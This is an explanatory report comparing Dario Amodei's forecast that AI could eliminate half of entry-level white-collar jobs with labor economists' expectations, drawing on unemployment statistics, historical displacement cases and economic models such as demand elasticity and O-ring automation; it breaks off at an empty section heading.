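# Why AI builders and labor economists disagree about Amodei's job-loss predictions

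## What Amodei predicted and what labor economists expect instead

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now draft text, review documents and write computer code, which is much of the work that companies give to junior office staff. The best-known pessimistic forecast of the resulting job losses comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. He has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Most labor economists and bank forecasters expect a far smaller rise in unemployment, which would fade as people moved into other work.

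This report uses "AI builders" for people who expect large job losses and "labor economists" for those who expect jobs to recover as they did after earlier technologies. These labels are loose, since several prominent people hold the view that their profession mostly rejects.

### The forecast in Amodei's words

In a May 2025 interview for *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, Amodei said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and that unemployment could reach 10–20 percent, both within one to five years. The fields he had in mind included technology, finance, law and consulting. This wording is the reporters' paraphrase. The closest direct quotation describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". The job-loss and unemployment figures are both stated as possibilities,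 without probabilities.

In January 2026, Amodei spoke about job losses twice at Davos, the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. On a panel with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the moderator reminded him of his prediction about the loss of half of entry-level jobs and asked whether it would now take longer. "I have about the same view," he answered, according to the Forum's transcript. He did not give an unemployment rate on the panel. He said AI had had no effect on the labor market when he first made the prediction, but that he now saw perhaps the beginnings of one in software. He also said he could imagine Anthropic needing fewer junior people and, later, fewer mid-level ones.

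The unemployment figure from Davos comes from a separate interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. In Chiang's transcript in *Read With Me*, Amodei said that growth of 5 or 10 percent together with 10 percent unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", only unprecedented. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* also gives 10 percent. Accounts that attribute 10–20 percent to Davos most likely took the range from the previous May. Amodei's remark was about what is possible, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. Press reports also exaggerated the jobs figure. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying at Davos that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, omitting "entry-level" and "could".

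A few days later he published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its central sentence on jobs: within one to five years, AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs". "Will" is firmer than the "could" he used in 2025, but "disrupt" is softer than "wipe out", since a disrupted job can survive with different tasks. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei kept "could", writing that AI "could displace" half of these jobs, as quoted by Teddy Tawil of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank (Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*). The range 10–20 percent does appear in the essay's discussion of labor, but as a rate of annual economic growth.

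Amodei has some confidence in the direction of his prediction but much less in its numbers. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the relevant passages. Near the start, Amodei warned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagines. He would still "bet pretty strongly against" the labor market absorbing AI roughly as it absorbed earlier technologies, partly because AI is improving so fast and across so many kinds of mental work.

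At Davos, Amodei still counted his forecast from its original date, saying "One to five years as of six months ago". Counted from May 2025, the forecast period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. If the count starts with the essay instead, the period runs from January 2027 to January 2031. Low unemployment in 2026 therefore doesn't prove the forecast wrong, and a jump in 2029 would still fit it. The range is wide because Amodei thinks AI better than people at essentially everything may be only one or two years away, and he allows the remaining time for companies to adopt it.

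That allowance looks sensible, because in an earlier forecast Amodei judged the technology well but overestimated how fast it would spread. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that in early 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. By January 2026 this was largely true inside Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was 20 to 40 percent.

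### Half a percentage point

In January 2026, Transformer, a publication that covers AI and its politics, compared the two positions in *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The people it cites as warning of mass unemployment include Amodei, Senator Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum are on the other side, with models that show rising productivity and a small increase in unemployment during the transition. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, falls somewhere between. He noted that there had still been enough jobs for people after earlier technologies arrived, but added, "This may be different."

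Amodei spoke of 10–20 percent unemployment, but Goldman Sachs expects the rate to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. In August 2025 the bank was "skeptical that AI will lead to large employment reductions" over the coming decade. Goldman estimated what will probably happen, whereas Amodei described what could happen within five years. A forecaster could consistently believe that a half-point rise is the most likely result and that 10 percent unemployment has, say, a one in ten chance. The two views conflict because Goldman's estimate assumes an ordinary recovery, which Amodei is betting against.

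Transformer traces the gap to two disagreements, over how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread through the economy (diffusion). MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is sceptical on both counts. In late 2024 he estimated that AI would be ready to take over, or even heavily assist with, only about 5 percent of jobs over the next decade. Kweilin Ellingrud of the McKinsey Global Institute sees "huge swaths of the economy" where generative AI will not replace most of the work for a long time, if ever. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, answers that AI has kept improving across a wide range of mental tasks and that "we don't know where the ceiling is".

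AI builders and labor economists disagree less about the next few years than about what follows. Both expect fewer junior hires, some layoffs and pressure on workers to retrain. They disagree about whether AI will then level off and remain a tool, or keep improving until it can do nearly all paid work.

### What the statistics measure

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The labor force is everyone who is working or looking for work, so it excludes retired people, students who are not looking for work, and people who have given up looking. The labor force participation rate is the share of all adults who are in the labor force, and it falls when people stop looking for work. In the United States it is a little above 60 percent, so close to 40 percent of adults have no job at any given time, most of them by choice or because of age.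 When Amodei spoke of 20 percent of people without jobs, he clearly meant the unemployment rate, because the share of all adults without jobs is already close to twice that.

Unemployment and labor force participation need to be read together, especially for young workers. Axios described how employers might first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only then replace staff. The first two steps harm people who do not yet have a job. A graduate who finds no opening as an analyst and enrolls in a master's program instead lowers participation but does not raise unemployment. One sceptic accounted for this when he made a ten-year public bet against mass technological unemployment. He described the terms in ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank that favors rapid automation. He won the bet, which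 required participation above 60 percent and unemployment below 7.5 percent by June 2025.

Forecasts about AI also use a measure called exposure, which scores how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. The best-known exposure study, by researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, covered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It found that for more than 46 percent of workers, GPT-4 could speed up over half of their tasks once other companies had built the software they were likely to build around it. Tawil treats such results as an upper bound on disruption. A high score means AI could do or speed up many of an occupation's tasks, but it doesn't show whether employers will then need fewer people.

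The number of jobs lost depends partly on whether AI does a task in place of a worker (automation) or helps a worker do it (augmentation). Anthropic's data in May 2025 showed mostly augmentation, but Amodei told Axios that companies would shift toward automation in perhaps a couple of years or less. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If AI helps two junior lawyers review the contracts that used to occupy four, the firm no longer needs the other two unless cheaper reviews bring in twice the business.

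### From percentages to people

The US labor force has about 170 million people, and the unemployment rate in mid-2026 was 4.3 percent, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The disputed rates convert to the following numbers of people.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase over mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.8 million | none |
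| 4.3% (mid-2026) | 7.3 million | none |
| 4.8% (half a point more) | 8.2 million | 0.9 million |
| 10% | 17 million | 9.7 million |
| 20% | 34 million | 26.7 million |

More than 8 million Americans lost their jobs in the recession that began in 2008, and unemployment reached about 10 percent, according to an OpenStax textbook. The bottom of Amodei's range is roughly equal to that peak. Unemployment briefly went higher in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, but it stayed above 10 percent for long only in the Great Depression.

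Nobody knows how many jobs "half of entry-level white-collar jobs" would be, because no official statistic counts them. The writer Robin Sloan made a rough estimate of two million, using government tables that show about 40 million people in professional and related occupations and assuming that one in ten is at entry level. ITIF puts the upper limit for entry-level white-collar jobs much higher, at just under 15 percent of the labor force. Losing half of those over five years would mean 2.6 million jobs a year, or 13 million in all. The estimates differ more than sixfold, almost entirely because of definitions, such as whether a bank's call-center clerk is a white-collar worker or an accountant in her third year is still at entry level. ITIF's figure looks high. Its upper limit implies about 26 million entry-level jobs, while Axios counts 34 million jobs at all levels in the core white-collar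 industries, so ITIF must be including a great many office jobs in hospitals, schools, shops and government.

Losing these jobs would not by itself bring 10 percent unemployment on Sloan's figure, but it could on ITIF's. On Sloan's figure, two million more people would be unemployed, which would raise the rate to about 5.5 percent even if none of them found other work. On ITIF's figure, the rate would reach about 12 percent if all 13 million people stayed unemployed and kept looking. For the rate to reach 10 percent, roughly three in four of them would have to be unemployed at the same time. Even if every entry-level white-collar job disappeared, rather than the half Amodei speaks of, and nobody who lost one found other work, ITIF's ceiling would put unemployment slightly below 20 percent. The upper end of his range therefore requires heavy losses among senior staff or in other kinds of work,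 or a collapse in spending that causes wider job losses.

ITIF draws a more reassuring conclusion from its own numbers. Employers lay off or fire around 20 million American workers in a normal year, so an extra 2.6 million equals about six weeks of routine turnover. That is a fair comparison of job losses, but unemployment also depends on how long people take to find new jobs. The extra unemployment at any time is roughly the number of jobs lost per year multiplied by the average search time in years. If 2.6 million people a year lose their jobs to AI and each needs six months to find another, 1.3 million more people are unemployed at once. That adds about 0.8 of a percentage point to the unemployment rate, which is close to Goldman's result. To add the 9.7 million unemployed people needed to reach Amodei's 10 percent, the same job losses would require an average search of more than three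 and a half years.

### What has to be true for the forecast to hold

Tawil reduces the case for mass displacement to three premises: AI becomes capable enough, employers adopt it quickly, and too few new opportunities appear. The third can be split in two, making four premises in total, because an economy can create plenty of jobs that the people out of work cannot take.

1. **Capability.** AI can do most of the work in the jobs at stake, reliably enough that a person does not have to do it again.
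2. **Adoption.** Employers replace workers with it within a few years, by layoffs or by not hiring.
3. **Weak job creation.** Lower prices and higher incomes do not create enough other jobs for people.
4. **Slow re-employment.** People who lose their jobs do not find new ones in time, because they lack the training, live in the wrong place or cannot accept the pay.

Amodei's argument works only if all four premises are true, so his critics need only one to be false. If someone gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. A person can therefore find each step likely and still think the conclusion improbable.

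The AI builders' best reply is that the premises share a cause, so the later ones become far more likely once the first is true. An AI system that can do a paralegal's job may soon be able to do the job the paralegal retrains for. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, told Transformer that AI may end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". At Davos, Amodei granted that labor markets adapt, as when farmers became factory workers and then office workers, but said he worried that AI's progress would "overwhelm our ability to adapt". On this view, 70 percent is much too low for the third and fourth premises, given the first. The argument then depends almost entirely on how capable AI becomes, and a model that is merely very good at office work would not be enough.

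Transformer describes two disagreements, which correspond to capability and adoption. It leaves out the dispute over how strongly and how fast AI will create new work, which Tawil treats as equally important. Two people can agree on what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how many companies will use it, but their forecasts can still differ by millions of jobs if they disagree about new work.

### Who believes what

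Tawil sorts the participants into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade, with little job creation to offset the loss. The patient think it will be more than ten years before AI can complete many work tasks reliably, and that its effects on employment will take several decades. The excited disagree among themselves about the pace of progress but expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it removes.

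Each of these groups includes people from more than one profession. Tawil places the economist Anton Korinek among the alarmed, alongside Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Korinek told Transformer that intelligent machines would also learn newly invented jobs and do them more efficiently than people, leaving displaced workers with "nothing to switch to". The patient include Acemoglu, but the people most closely associated with that view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The excited include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who take large-scale job creation for granted, and the labor economist David Autor, who thinks it is possible but not certain.

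Even individuals are hard to assign to one side. Tawil counts Altman among the alarmed, yet in May 2025 Axios had presented him as an optimist in contrast to Amodei. Hassabis builds the same kind of systems as Amodei, but he told the Davos audience that in the near term he expects the normal pattern, in which some jobs disappear and better ones appear. He said the economy would be in "uncharted territory" only after AI matches people across the board. Amodei suggested that they might be saying the same thing on different timelines. Economists' views were also changing by April 2026, after they had often come close to dismissing the threat, according to The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026).

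Anthropic is divided too. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) presented the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but it was only a partial one. McCrory was describing the labor market up to mid-2026, when the period Amodei's prediction covers had begun about two months earlier and had almost four years left.

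## What earlier technologies did to jobs

Economists who expect a recovery start from a long run of failed predictions. As Transformer recounts, people expected the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, farm machinery, cash machines and the internet to cause mass unemployment, and none of them did. Goldman Sachs wrote in 2025 that such predictions "have a long history but a poor track record". After each of these technologies there were, in time, enough jobs for the next generation. People often conclude more than that from this history, but in several well-documented cases many of the people who lost their jobs did not find comparable ones.

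### Farms, factories and bank branches

Farming is the largest case of technology replacing jobs. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms, and agriculture made up 50 to 60 percent of European employment. Both shares are now in the low single digits. Machines took over the work in stages. Better plows made each farmer more productive, then seed drills and threshing machines did whole parts of the job. Farmers could still prosper at that stage, because a farmer who had to do only a tenth of the work by hand could produce ten times as much, provided people would buy it. Farm employment collapsed only when tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything, and by then factories, and later offices, were hiring. Over the 250 years, the American share fell by an average of about a third of a percentage point a year, slow enough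 for much of the decline to happen through children choosing different work from their parents.

Electricity took decades to change industry because businesses had to redesign their buildings and routines around it. At first, factory owners tended to replace the steam engine with one large motor and keep the old shafts, belts and floor plan. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work. Delays like this give workers time to adjust. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) describes an even longer one at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish, because nearly everything else the company did was tied to the work of its operators.

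Cash machines are often cited as an example of automation that didn't eliminate a job. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a technology writer, gives part of the usual account: the machines took over routine cash handling, while other computer systems let more bank employees sell loans, mortgages and investments. Branches that needed fewer tellers were also cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of American tellers held up for decades. The usual account often leaves out that teller employment has fallen steeply since about 2010, as customers moved to banking by phone and computer.

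### How much of today's work is new

Lost jobs are much easier to see than new ones, and until recently almost nobody had measured new work directly. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added to the census since 1940. Census clerks use an index of some 35,000 titles to sort the job descriptions people write on their forms. When clerks repeatedly find a description that fits no title, managers decide whether to add it. The economists compared successive editions of the index and excluded titles that were only rewordings of old ones. The remaining additions include "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000.

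Tawil repeats a popular but overstated version of the finding, that three in five of the jobs people held in 2018 belonged to professions unknown in 1940. Many new titles are specialties within an old occupation, or small trades that grew until the Census Bureau noticed them. "Sommelier," for example, entered the index in 2010, but restaurants had employed wine waiters long before. The 60 percent figure also depends on an assumption, because the bureau does not count the people under each title. If half the titles in an occupation were new, the economists assumed that half its workers held them. When they checked this against individual records from 1940, they found that occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the method may overstate new work. The index also keeps many obsolete titles, which probably lowers the estimate.

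The kind of new work has also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. Autor and colleagues matched patents to occupations and found that employment fell in occupations exposed to inventions that automate tasks and grew in those exposed to inventions that make workers' output more valuable. The losses seem to have become larger after 1980 while the gains have not, though the economists caution that their measures are too rough to settle this. If the estimates are right, the balance between these losses and gains was already shifting against workers decades before generative AI.

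### Weavers, operators and factory towns

Machines displaced British cotton spinners and, within a few decades, handloom weavers, but the spinners did well. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes both cases. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Many former spinners took up handloom weaving, which paid well because cheap yarn was suddenly plentiful. Then factories installed power looms, about 2,400 by 1813 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, when cotton factory workers earned about 124. Adjusted for prices, weavers' pay fell to roughly a quarter of its level in their best years.

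Tawil writes that employment in weaving also fell sharply, but much later. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level until the early 1830s. They kept working, but for longer hours and much less money. Some refused factory discipline, but most had no better job to move to. Lancashire, where many of them lived, had no other booming industry, machines already did much of the spinning, and the cotton factories were not growing fast enough to employ them. Because the weavers still had work, an unemployment rate would not have shown most of this hardship. Real wages across Britain stayed roughly flat into the 1820s and probably did not start rising until the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity from about 1850, when a weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been almost 70.

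American telephone operators most resemble the workers in Amodei's forecast because theirs was an entry-level job. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared smaller US cities that switched to dial telephones before 1940 with others that had not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operators made up only about 2 percent of employed women that age, but turnover was so high that the change may have eliminated a likely first job for up to 10 to 15 percent of some cohorts.

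Young women who came of age afterward were about as likely to work as before, but they became typists, secretaries and restaurant staff instead. This estimate is not precise enough to firmly rule out a drop in their employment rate as large as the loss of operator jobs. Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through later censuses and compared them with similar women. Ten years on, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working because of the switch. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have dropped into a lower-paid occupation. In a small survey published by the US Department of Labor in 1933, 51 of 78 displaced operators had work a year later, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

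The best recent evidence on displaced workers comes from trade. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese competition. A worker whose plant closes has the same problem whether the cause is imports or machines, and here the economists could follow individuals for almost two decades. By 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the number lost in the affected areas. But *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the share of residents in work had still not recovered in 2019, nine years after the surge of imports leveled off.

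Autor and colleagues call the job market's adjustment to the imports "generational". The new jobs mostly went to new people: immigrants, women, college graduates, and young adults who had been children when the imports arrived. About two-thirds of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Most of the original manufacturing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower pay growth. Others stopped working, and few moved into other industries. The original workers also became less likely to move away, contrary to what economists had expected.

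The evidence that overall employment recovers is much stronger than the evidence that displaced workers do. The spinners are the clearest example of people who lost their work to machines and soon found work as good. Of the four premises behind the forecast of mass unemployment, the historical record counts against the premise that few new jobs will be created and supports the premise that displaced workers will be slow to find work.

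But the China shock gives little support to Amodei's prediction of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. At the height of the shock, the national unemployment rate never went much above 6 percent. The workers affected were a small part of the labor force, and much of the harm took the form of low pay or early retirement, which the unemployment rate doesn't count. For unemployment to reach double digits, AI would have to do similar harm to workers in many more occupations at once.

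### Why Amodei expects a break with the past

Amodei accepts the history of farming and grants that AI might follow the same pattern, but he gives four reasons to think it probably won't.

One reason Amodei expects AI to be different is speed. In two years, he writes, AI models went from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people cannot change careers at that rate. He concedes that speed alone makes a transition more painful without preventing a recovery. Whether his forecast would be unusually fast depends on how many jobs it covers. If half of entry-level white-collar jobs means two million, as Sloan estimated, losing them over five years would displace about 0.24 percent of the labor force a year, slower than the average decline of farming. At ITIF's upper limit of 13 million, the pace would be 1.5 percent a year, more than four times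 as fast as farming. The telephone operators also show that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of one occupation, at least for newcomers to the job market. AT&T's long delay shows that a technology can be ready decades before a company reorganizes around it, so the pace of job losses depends on how quickly employers adopt AI, not just on how quickly research advances.

Amodei's argument about breadth is stronger. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so people could move to the other fields if AI disrupted only one, but not if it disrupted all of them at once. The historical cases fit this well. Spinners could become weavers because nobody had yet mechanized weaving on a large scale, but when mechanization reached weaving, machines already did much of the spinning. The young women who would have become telephone operators found office work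 because dial exchanges did not automate it. In each case the outcome depended heavily on whether neighboring work was still open to people. Amodei goes further and, like Korinek, expects AI to be good at newly created jobs too, a prediction that no earlier technology can test.

Amodei also expects AI to displace people by level of ability rather than by occupation. AI coding went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he expects other office work to follow. People with lower general ability would then lose ground in every field at once, so retraining would not help them much. He fears an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". The China shock is a partial precedent, since employment fell sharply for the lowest-paid manufacturing workers, while the best-paid had nearly caught up with their peers elsewhere by 2019. But pay is a poor measure of ability, and the weavers were well paid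 before lower-paid factory hands undercut them. This reason also fits poorly with Amodei's own forecast about entry-level jobs. Banks and law firms recruit their juniors from among strong students, who lack experience more than ability. If AI displaces the least able first, it should threaten many routine clerks of all ages before it threatens these juniors.

The last reason is that AI may quickly close the gaps that machines leave for workers to fill. If loading material into a machine takes 1 percent of the effort of making the product by hand, a worker can produce a hundred times as much by loading the machine, and the job survives in a new form. Amodei expects such gaps to close quickly with AI, because developers collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them. Early image generators, for instance, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, but developers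 soon fixed this. Earlier technologies closed gaps too, but slowly. Harvesting machinery eventually did nearly all the work that plows and seed drills had left to people, and phone banking took over much of what cash machines had left to tellers. If AI shortens this process from decades to months, Amodei is right that the difference matters. But training a better model would not remove every obstacle. AT&T kept its operators so long because the rest of its business was built around them.

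Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that physical strength stopped being worth much once the industrial revolution produced machines stronger than people, and that AI could do the same to intelligence. Workers got through the earlier change because they could still sell their skill and judgment. If those lose their value too, the remaining jobs would mostly be physical work and work where customers want a human being. Amodei doubts that either would employ most people, because AI will speed up robotics and many people already find it easier to confide in AI than in a therapist. But intelligence is much less like a single quantity than strength is, so a system that reasons better than a junior lawyer may still be unable to take responsibility for the advice or calm a frightened client.

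### Is the past a fair comparison?

The record contains only a handful of major transitions, which is a weak basis for confidence. If the chance that employment recovers after a major new technology were only 70 percent, six recoveries in a row would still happen about 12 percent of the time, even if the six cases were independent. They were not, since several overlapped in the same growing economies. More importantly, every recovery depended on the machines being unable to learn the jobs that people moved into, and AI may not have that limit. Economists can fairly conclude from the record that predictions of permanent mass unemployment have been wrong so far, and that recovery can take longer than the rest of a displaced worker's career, but they cannot use it to reliably estimate the chance that employment will recover after AI.

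None of this shows that AI will turn out differently. Every major technology was new in some important respect, and people who predicted permanent unemployment because of it were wrong each time. People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing the danger to jobs. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was encouraged in this view by how easily displaced spinners had found other work, and changed his mind when he saw how badly the weavers suffered. In 1821 he published a retraction, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labor did, there would be no demand for labor.

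Amodei essentially argues that Ricardo's condition may soon be met. It went unmet for two centuries because machines always left something that people did better. Judging whether AI will be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones, at a lower cost than people, requires evidence about AI itself.

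## Why economists expect lost jobs to be replaced

Economists have a theory of why employment recovered after earlier technologies, and most of them expect it to apply to AI. The theory starts from the fact that a job is made up of many tasks, and machines rarely take over all of them at once. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) traces what happens to the demand for labor when machines take over some of these tasks. In this theory, employment recovers only under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement with AI builders is about whether those conditions will hold.

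### The task model

Suppose junior staff at a law firm review contracts, draft letters and talk to clients. If AI takes over the reviewing, the firm needs fewer hours of human work per case, which is the displacement effect. Each case costs less, so the firm can lower its fees. Clients then bring more cases, and people still have to draft the letters and talk to the clients. Clients can also spend what they save on fees elsewhere. Economists call these gains the productivity effect. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as checking the AI's reviews or advising small businesses that couldn't afford a lawyer before.

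Whether demand for labor rises or falls depends on the relative size of these effects. Total wages equal the value of what an industry produces multiplied by the share that goes to labor. Automation lowers labor's share, so total wages fall unless the value of output grows enough to make up for it. If the share falls from 60 to 50 percent, for example, the value of output has to grow by more than 20 percent before total wages rise. New tasks push labor's share back up, and in this model they always raise the demand for labor.

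Mediocre technology can therefore be worse for workers than excellent technology. In Tawil's example, a store replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. If the kiosks are barely cheaper than the cashiers, groceries cost about the same as before and shoppers buy no more, so almost nothing offsets the three lost jobs. Much cheaper kiosks would displace the same cashiers but leave shoppers with more money to spend.

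Acemoglu and Restrepo, who created the model, found little reassurance in the recent American record. Using industry data, they attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. This agrees with the evidence from census job titles.

### What customers do when the price falls

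Suppose a firm spends 100 hours reviewing 100 contracts, and AI then halves the time each review takes, so the same work takes 50 hours. Suppose also that wages are the firm's only cost, the AI is free, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, so the price halves too. Whether the firm cuts staff depends on how many more reviews its clients buy. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. These percentages compound over a large price cut, so halving the price multiplies purchases by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

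| Elasticity of demand | Reviews sold at half the price | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | down 29% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | up 100% |

In general, when productivity rises in an industry, employment there rises if the elasticity of demand is above one and falls if it is below one. Bessen (2019) derives this rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. If output per hour rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent and purchases rise by *e* percent, where *e* is the elasticity. Each unit takes 1 percent less labor, so total hours change by *e* − 1 percent.

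The rule makes the optimists' case look stronger than it is when labor is only part of the cost. If wages are half the cost of a review and the other half doesn't change, halving the hours lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the firm then sells 178 reviews but needs only 89 hours of labor, down from 100, so it cuts staff even though demand is highly elastic. To keep everyone, it would need an elasticity of about 2.4. Some of the other costs pay workers at the firm's suppliers, so the economy as a whole loses less work than the firm's own staff do.

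The last row of the table is a version of the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, observed that as steam engines used coal more efficiently, total coal consumption rose. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo makes the same argument about labor. Amodei adopted the argument in May 2026. Greater efficiency raises total use only where demand is elastic enough, though people sometimes cite the paradox as if it were a law.

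Demand can also stop being elastic. In what Bessen calls very rough estimates for three American industries, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth was expensive, each price cut brought in new buyers and new uses, such as curtains. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales very little. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

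By Bessen's rule, faster improvement creates jobs faster where demand is elastic and people still do part of the work, so the speed of AI progress, which Amodei's argument relies on, doesn't by itself imply unemployment. But when prices fall quickly, customers also sooner reach the point where they want little more of the product, which took most of two centuries in the case of cotton.

Bessen says that how elastic demand for office work will be is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal. A company needs one set of audited accounts a year and won't order a second if the price halves, but many companies would commission far more software if it were cheap. In one case that resembles Amodei's forecast, software that searches legal documents for evidence spread widely while the number of paralegals rose, though the software left paralegals plenty to do.

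### Why the last tenth of a job can become more valuable

Adding up the tasks AI can do makes sense only if the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every step has to go right, and named his model after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. David Autor later applied the idea to automation, writing that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do but that the rest of the work depends on.

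Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation frees the worker's time for the bottleneck. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas explains their model. The value of a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and the quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the time spent on it. For example, a lawyer who spends one hour on each of ten tasks, doing each at a quality of 1, produces an output of 1. If AI takes over nine of the tasks at the same quality, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on the last one, such as advising the client. The quality of that task rises to 10, and so does the output, because the other nine qualities still multiply to 1.

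Output in this model depends heavily on the AI's quality. If AI does each of the nine tasks at 90 percent of the lawyer's quality, output rises to only 3.9, because the shortfalls compound. At 77 percent, output is about what the lawyer produced alone, and at 70 percent it falls to 0.4. A firm might therefore automate almost nothing until AI is quite good and then automate several tasks together. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

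The tenfold gain is much less believable than the mechanism. A lawyer who spends ten hours with a client instead of one will hardly give advice ten times as good. The lawyer is more likely to spend the spare time on more clients, and then the firm needs ten times as many clients to keep all its lawyers busy. The outcome therefore depends again on elasticity. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that the remaining work may become a better job or may employ fewer people. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated workers' skills at different tasks and project that moderate exposure to generative AI benefits workers on average. Moderate exposure leaves a worker with other tasks to concentrate on.

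If AI takes over the last task as well, the worker has nothing left to do in that job, no matter how much customers buy. Employers also have more reason to automate each task as fewer remain. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm spends the $10 million and keeps paying the salary, but if it is the only task left, the firm can stop paying the salary. A worker can therefore be most valuable shortly before becoming unnecessary, so rising pay in an occupation is poor evidence that the occupation is safe.

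### Jobs that come apart and jobs that do not

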